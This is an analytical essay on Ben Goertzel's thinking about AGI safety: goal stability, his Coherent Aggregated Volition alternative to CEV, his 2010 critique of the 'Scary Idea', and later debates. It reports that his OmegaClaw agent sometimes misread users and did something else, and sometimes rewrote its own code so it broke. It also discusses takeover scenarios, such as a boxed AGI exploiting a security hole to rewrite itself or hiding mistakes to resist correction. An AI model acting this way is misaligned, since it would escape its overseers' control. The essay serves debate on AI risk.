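In June 2020, Goertzel (2020) considered an AI whose goal includes improving that goal while preserving its spirit. He argued that the resulting series of goals might converge, much as successive stages of the Koch snowflake, a fractal curve, differ less and less. A mind that had already rewritten itself many times could then keep its goals roughly constant. But an AI with human-like goals would be at the start of the series, and he knew of no reason to expect its goals to stay close to the original ones. Convergence therefore offers people little reassurance, because the AI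 might stop caring about them before its goals settle.

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel proposed letting an AI mix goal stability with moderate change, depending on the situation. In 2026 he also began to consider accidental damage, writing in *Goals That Grow Back* that an AI "possesses" a goal only if the rest of its mind would regenerate the goal after it was deleted. Goal drift stays below a fixed limit if the repair between changes always undoes more drift than the next round of changes and damage adds. Goertzel proposes to test this by copying an AI, deleting a goal and some of its supporting memories, and timing the recovery.

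He hadn't yet run the experiments, but having something to measure is progress since 2008. One drawback of the approach is that a goal that grows back is hard to remove if the designers chose it badly.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition and Goertzel's alternative

In March 2010 Goertzel considered goal stability the main open question in making AGI beneficial. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had called goal stability relatively straightforward in theory and found it harder to choose something good for the AI to do. He proposed that the AI act on what humanity would want under better conditions.

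Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known. Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) extends this to everything people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were.

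The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would give a wish less weight if it was hard to predict, self-contradictory or too remote for the person to recognise now. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut down.

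Goertzel replied in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* on 12 March 2010. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder isn't part of Fred's volition. Goertzel rewrote the story so that Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, which would disgust a better Fred. By the same reasoning, Fred doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of anything that told him what he really wanted in this way. He preferred the ordinary sense of "volition", in which Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

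The marriage example is a little unfair to CEV, because the AI would act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes have in common, and those might well include letting people choose whom to marry. Goertzel's practical objections are stronger. An inconsistent person could develop in many directions, and somebody would have to decide how to average the possible future Freds. In experiments with a reasoning program, he had found that repairing inconsistent beliefs one at a time sometimes produced a set far from the original, even when a consistent set was close by. He also thought that outgrowing one's illusions was part of being human, and that an AI shouldn't skip to the end of the process.

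Goertzel's alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), uses the goals and beliefs people have now. He called a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs", and kept the two together because the meaning of a goal often depends on beliefs. The AI would look for a gobs that did well on logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to everyone's gobses, and evidence for its beliefs. One simple version would give each measure a weight and choose the gobs *g* with the highest total:

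score(*g*) = *a* × consistency + *b* × compactness + *c* × similarity + *d* × evidence.

Goertzel left open the weights and the methods of averaging and measuring evidence. He considered this an advantage, since people could argue about the settings and produce a family of human-friendly goal systems. He didn't claim CAV was provably safe, but he thought researchers could already try it on simple software agents, and perhaps on all of humanity within a few decades, once scanners could read goals and beliefs from people's brains.

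CEV and CAV can give different results. In a village of ten people, for example, seven might want to keep the other three away from the well. Everybody knows there is plenty of water, but the seven dislike the three, though they wish they were more generous. Both policies are consistent and easy to state, and there are no false beliefs to correct, so CAV chooses the one more similar to what the villagers want. Keeping the three out matches the wishes of 70% of the village and letting them in matches 30%, so CAV keeps them out. Under CEV, the AI would work out what the seven would want if they were as generous as they wish to be. If they would predictably lose their dislike, all ten would agree to let the three use the well.

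If the seven had instead wrongly believed that the well was running dry, CAV's evidence measure would have counted against that belief, and the two methods might have agreed. CAV can correct factual mistakes, but it doesn't remove desires that people would rather not have.

### Objections to the proposal

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A review of proposals toward safe AI* complained that CAV keeps people's "death-to-outgroups volitions unmodified and thereby destroys the world". This goes too far, because the victims' wishes count too, and people's hatreds are mostly aimed at different groups. But a small group that most people disliked, like the three villagers, would have little protection. Goertzel had admitted that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would.

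Another commenter asked how anyone knew that CEV would do better. The reply was that Yudkowsky had never specified how to extrapolate people's wishes, and that some methods would probably remove murderous wishes while others wouldn't. This is a serious gap in CEV, but CAV doesn't fill it, because it uses people's wishes as they are, including the murderous ones.

On Goertzel's blog, Ed Porter pointed out that an AI should consider how much each goal matters to the people who hold it. In the village, the three might be desperate for water and the seven only mildly hostile, yet the similarity measure could still favour the seven by 70 to 30. Yudkowsky had allowed for strength of feeling, at least in theory. Goertzel replied to Porter that a fuller write-up would deal with such details.

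Porter also doubted that the governments and companies controlling the first AGIs would give them goals that served everybody, and wanted to improve politics first. Goertzel didn't expect politics to improve much while human brains stayed the same. He thought CAV could produce something valuable anyway, because human goals are very similar compared with all the goals a mind could have. That may be true, but the differences are still large enough to cause wars.

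Tim Tyler asked what would happen if AGI arrived before the brain scanners. Goertzel answered that an AGI that generally tried to please people might develop the scanners and then adopt CAV. Tyler said this assumed a solution to the problem. He was right, since an AGI that reliably tries to please people already has much of what CAV is supposed to provide. Goertzel agreed that building a reasonably benevolent AGI on the first attempt was the hard problem, and said he had spent most of his research energy on it for 14 years.

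He revised the proposal in 2012 as Coherent Blended Volition. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he thought CAV was too easy to misread as an average of people's values. He wanted a "conceptual blend" that would combine different outlooks creatively. The misreading was understandable, since average similarity was one of his four measures. For the village, a good blend might be to dig a second well, which nobody had asked for. But many blends are possible, and somebody would still have to decide what makes one better than another.

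## The October 2010 post against the "Scary Idea", its readers and its sequel

Goertzel wrote his best-known post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, because readers had attacked an earlier one. After he published his plans and budget for OpenCog on 10 October 2010, many commenters influenced by the Singularity Institute wrote that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everybody. Some hoped the project would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Over the next couple of weeks, several people emailed Goertzel to ask where exactly he disagreed with the institute, and he published the post on 29 October in reply.

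The "Scary Idea" is Goertzel's label for the claim that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or nearly so, is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, and thought that nanotechnology and biotechnology could too. He objected to "highly likely" and to its consequence, that anyone who fully accepted the idea would have to stop building AGI and publishing theories of how to build it.

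### The four premises

Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the idea, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. So he put one together from things that people around the institute often said. This argument depends on the notion of a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves its own intelligence too fast for people to intervene.

| Premise | Goertzel's answer in 2010 |
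|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose them | Doubtful, because values have kept changing and seem fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI is intelligent enough, and people could hardly stop it | Possible, at unknown odds, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person |
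| A hard takeoff without proven Friendliness would very probably go badly | Unknown, and dependent on features of the AGI that researchers will discover by experiment |

Goertzel granted that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. In the LessWrong thread on his post, one commenter found his reconstruction of the argument "completely congruent" with what people wrote on the site.

Another commenter thought Goertzel had misdescribed the worry about fragile values, and that the main problem is that programmers underestimate how hard it is to give an AGI roughly human values in the first place. Goertzel gave this view some support when he wrote that human values are nebulous and ever-shifting, and that people mostly grasp them through empathy and experience. He meant this as a difficulty for anyone attempting a proof, but it is also a difficulty for anyone building an AGI without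 one. His appeal to history is also weak because, as a further commenter pointed out, human values change over generations, while a self-improving AGI might change in weeks.

The suggestion that intelligence might bring empathy set off a long quarrel. A commenter who supported it argued that by getting rid of people, an AGI would lose everything it could gain from cooperating with them. Another cited comparative advantage, the economists' principle that even a person who is better at everything gains from trade, since nobody can do everything at once. The best reply was that the principle assumes traders can't take each other apart, and a superintelligence might gain more from building something else out of a person's atoms than from trading with that person. This seems right, and it leaves the link between intelligence and empathy as a hope. Goertzel hadn't claimed much more, saying he was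 no more certain of the link than of its opposite.

On hard takeoff, Goertzel expected AGI to approach the dangerous level gradually, with plenty of warning. One LessWrong commenter answered that nuclear physics had also advanced gradually before the first bomb, and that understanding the bomb better wouldn't have protected anyone in Hiroshima. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, was more sceptical about takeoff than Goertzel was. The commenter argued that designing things gets harder as they get more complex, so each new version of an AGI might be only slightly better at designing the next one, and progress would level off.

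Goertzel also appealed to authority, naming Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as informed futurists who didn't accept the Scary Idea. His claim about Hanson, an economist, has support in the thread, where a commenter quoted Hanson as "pretty skeptical" that one unnoticed machine could take over the world within a month. The evidence on Bostrom, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, is less clear. When a commenter asked for a reference, someone cited his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which urges caution about unfriendly AGI. The commenter replied that Goertzel urged caution too, and that the question was whether Bostrom thought projects like OpenCog would probably end the human race unless somebody worked out a theory of Friendliness first. Nobody in the thread settled this, so Goertzel's claim about Bostrom had no support beyond his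 own word.

### Whether anyone could prove safety

Goertzel doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible, because a proof applies to the real world only through assumptions, and physicists keep revising their ideas about the world. He added that no proof could rule out aliens waiting to eat humanity once it reaches an IQ of 333. These objections are too broad, since they would count equally against an engineer's calculations for a bridge.

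Goertzel's two better arguments were that nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a goal precise enough for a theorem, and that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would, he suspected, have to be somewhat unpredictable.

One commenter thought Goertzel had overstated the institute's standard. As this person understood Yudkowsky, the AI would have to prove to itself that a change to its code preserved its values, and its designers would need a thorough understanding of morality but no proof that the AI was harmless. This standard is more modest, but nobody knew how to meet it either. Another commenter drew on Goertzel's own doubts to suggest that if proof is impossible and the stakes are this high, that could be a reason to leave AGI alone.

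### From "not shown to be likely" to "go ahead"

Goertzel objected that showing a disaster to be possible doesn't show it to be likely. This is true, but people take precautions against plenty of unlikely things. A LessWrong commenter made the point with invented numbers, giving successful AI development a value of 1, the end of humanity a value of −1,000,000, and stopping a value of 0. If *p* is the chance of disaster, then the expected value of going ahead is

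(1 − *p*) − 1,000,000*p*.

With a 1% chance of disaster, this comes to about −9,999. If Goertzel gave the Scary Idea only a 1% chance of being right, so that *p* fell to 0.01%, the result would still be about −99. Going ahead breaks even only when *p* is about one in a million. Goertzel could hardly claim the risk was that low, because he had just said he couldn't estimate it.

Some readers compared this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else, but a 1% chance isn't tiny. The weak point is the assumption that stopping has a value of zero, which holds only if nothing else happens. Goertzel argued that other people would keep developing AGI and other dangerous technologies, and that a good AGI might be humanity's best protection against them.

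Suppose that a careful team has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 3% chance. If the careful team stops and the careless one then has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk is 1.5%, so the careful team should continue. If the careless team has only a 25% chance of succeeding, the risk is 0.75%, so the careful team should stop. Goertzel's conclusion depends on who else is close to AGI and how careful they are, but he didn't estimate either, and most of his critics didn't try to.

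He also argued that delaying AGI lets people die. To match the Holocaust remark, he offered the slogan that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI are "killing my grandma", because AGI could cure disease. According to figures in the thread, about 150,000 people were dying each day, or 55 million a year, out of 6.8 billion. Even if AGI would end all deaths at once, a year's delay would therefore lose roughly as many lives, on average, as a 0.8% chance of killing everyone. One commenter recalled that people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes had put the risk from machine intelligence at 5%. At that figure, a delay of six years would be worthwhile if it removed the danger, or much longer if future generations count. The slogan is a good argument against waiting for ever, but it doesn't show that anyone should start before finding out how large the risk is.

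To find out, Goertzel proposed that researchers build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and work towards a theory that fitted the results. Humanity would then choose collectively whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies. But near the end of the post he wrote that the human race was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If he was right, pausing isn't available, though people would need that choice if the experiments went badly.

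A commenter proposed a version with a clearer stopping point. Builders could develop AGI as long as it had no power to rewrite itself or run factories, and could ask it to help design a provably Friendly successor. They would let it improve itself only after people had checked the proof. This might keep a careful project ahead of a reckless one, whereas banning all AGI work until somebody had a proof would not. Another commenter asked what would stop the AGI from finding a security hole and rewriting itself anyway, and there was no good answer.

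Goertzel was more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction. A reader asked whether this was just part of the Scary Idea. Someone else explained the difference by comparing a nuclear war with a nuclear test that sets fire to the atmosphere. Governments can try to control who has nuclear weapons, but nobody should run the first test if it might ignite the atmosphere.

### Who read it

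The post spread within days. A user submitted it to Hacker News on 30 October, where it got 36 points and 16 comments, and the LessWrong thread grew to several hundred comments. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished it. Its head, James Hughes, had similar doubts. According to a LessWrong commenter who had met him at a conference that month, he thought the Singularity Institute was too dramatic about hard takeoff and neglected more important ethical problems.

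Some of the readers were from Goertzel's field. The commenter who defended empathy had presented work at the 2009 and 2010 AGI conferences and had also replied on Goertzel's blog. Another, who was studying computational neuroscience, had discussed the question with both Goertzel and Yudkowsky at a Singularity Summit, one of the institute's public conferences, and sided with Goertzel.

Others had little patience with Goertzel. One wrote that just saying his brain didn't work right "isn't interesting", and wanted to discuss academic posturing as an explanation for his views. A second voted the post down, shocked that somebody so smart could say the argument hadn't been laid out, but later read the whole post, reversed the vote and agreed with most of it. Someone told the conference speaker to "stop wasting our time".

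The thread showed that Goertzel had a point about the missing argument. When one reader asked for a single link to a well-structured case for the Scary Idea, the closest anyone offered was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, and another reader looked through it without finding the argument. In a comment quoted in the thread, Goertzel said that people at the institute would usually tell him to read LessWrong, and when he said he had, they would explain that the argument was too complex for anyone to have had time to write it out. On 1 November a LessWrong user called XiXiDu posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, which got 36 points.

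These figures don't measure traffic, since votes and comments come only from readers who cared enough to respond. The post also criticised a community with a busy forum of its own, so its reception is a poor guide to how many people read Goertzel on Nauru.

### The exchange with Muehlhauser

In January 2012 Goertzel debated the subject in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with a long list of points on which Muehlhauser thought they agreed, including that AGI was likely within the century, that it could destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Muehlhauser suspected that their real disagreement was about how to reason.

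Muehlhauser recommended approximating the ideal rules of probability and decision theory as closely as possible. Goertzel replied that the mathematical arguments for those rules assume unlimited computing power, so they don't show that the rules are best for real minds. His objection to safety proofs is similar. Muehlhauser answered that a limited mind can still approximate an ideal, which is reasonable but leaves open which approximations work well in practice.

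The exchange also exposed a tension in Goertzel's view of goals. He defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, whatever those goals are. By that definition, a machine could be brilliant at turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Yet he felt this was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by Goertzel's own goals. Muehlhauser was right under the definition Goertzel was using. Goertzel wanted a richer definition that would make some goals unintelligent in themselves, but admitted he didn't have one. Without it, he had little reason to expect a very intelligent AGI to care about people.

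### What he kept and what he changed

Goertzel returned to provably safe AGI in a May 2024 essay. In October 2025 he answered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, with a newsletter post called *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He then debated Shapira, who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. The debate is undated but probably took place between April and June 2026, because Shapira's episode list from late March doesn't include it and Goertzel mentions in it work he hopes to finish by the end of the summer.

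Goertzel's views changed most on hard takeoff. In 2010 he wouldn't estimate the odds of one. In 2026 he told Shapira that he expected a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, and that the only reason it might not take a week was that a sensible AGI would be cautious about rewriting itself. Better software alone could make it ten or a hundred times more efficient. He still expects the takeoff to start only at about human level, but he now accepts most of a premise he once doubted. This also weakens his plan to learn from early systems, because he had imagined years or decades of experiments, and there may now be only months for systems at human level.

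In 2010 he called the premise about random minds plausible. He now has a better answer, which is that the premise hardly matters because nobody will build a mind at random. He says people will make AGIs out of their own goals and culture, much as parents raise particular children. For the same reason he calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, "dishonest and misleading", though he thinks it is probably true in principle. Language models fit his description better than anything that existed in 2010, since developers train them on human writing. But a system can learn a great deal about human values from books without adopting them.

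Goertzel used to have no opinion on whether a takeoff would go well, and now he has a partial answer. After much mathematical work in 2025, he convinced himself that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't show the same for an AGI barely at human level, so his argument doesn't cover the first AGIs, which are the ones people will have to get right. He also tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty AGI would become kind. He thinks the obstacle is that nobody has a workable formal model of the human world, which is close to what he said in 2010 about defining safety.

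His own experiments with OmegaClaw provide some evidence. OmegaClaw is an agent that combines a language model with a long-term memory and can rewrite its own code while talking to a user. According to Goertzel, it tries to do what people want but sometimes misunderstands them completely and does something else. It also occasionally rewrites itself so that it no longer works, so his team had it test each change on a copy of itself first. This is the kind of lesson he said early systems would teach, and it came from a system too weak to do much harm. OmegaClaw also illustrates the critics' point that an AI can mean well and still get things wrong. Its faults were easy to see and reverse, so the experiments provide little evidence about an AGI clever enough to hide its mistakes or resist correction. Goertzel also found that the agent became much less interesting when he cut it off from the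 internet, which suggests that studying stronger agents in isolation may not work well.

Goertzel still won't estimate the chance of catastrophe. When asked for a number, he jokingly offered π percent because π is a nice number. By the earlier arithmetic, even a π percent risk would justify a delay of about four years if the delay removed the risk. He worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when rival governments might push their systems to improve as fast as possible.

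Shapira then asked whether Goertzel would speed up everybody's research if he could, including that of the companies and governments he distrusts. Goertzel said yes, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway". His answer relies heavily on his being first, though after two decades his designs have come nowhere near a human-level machine.
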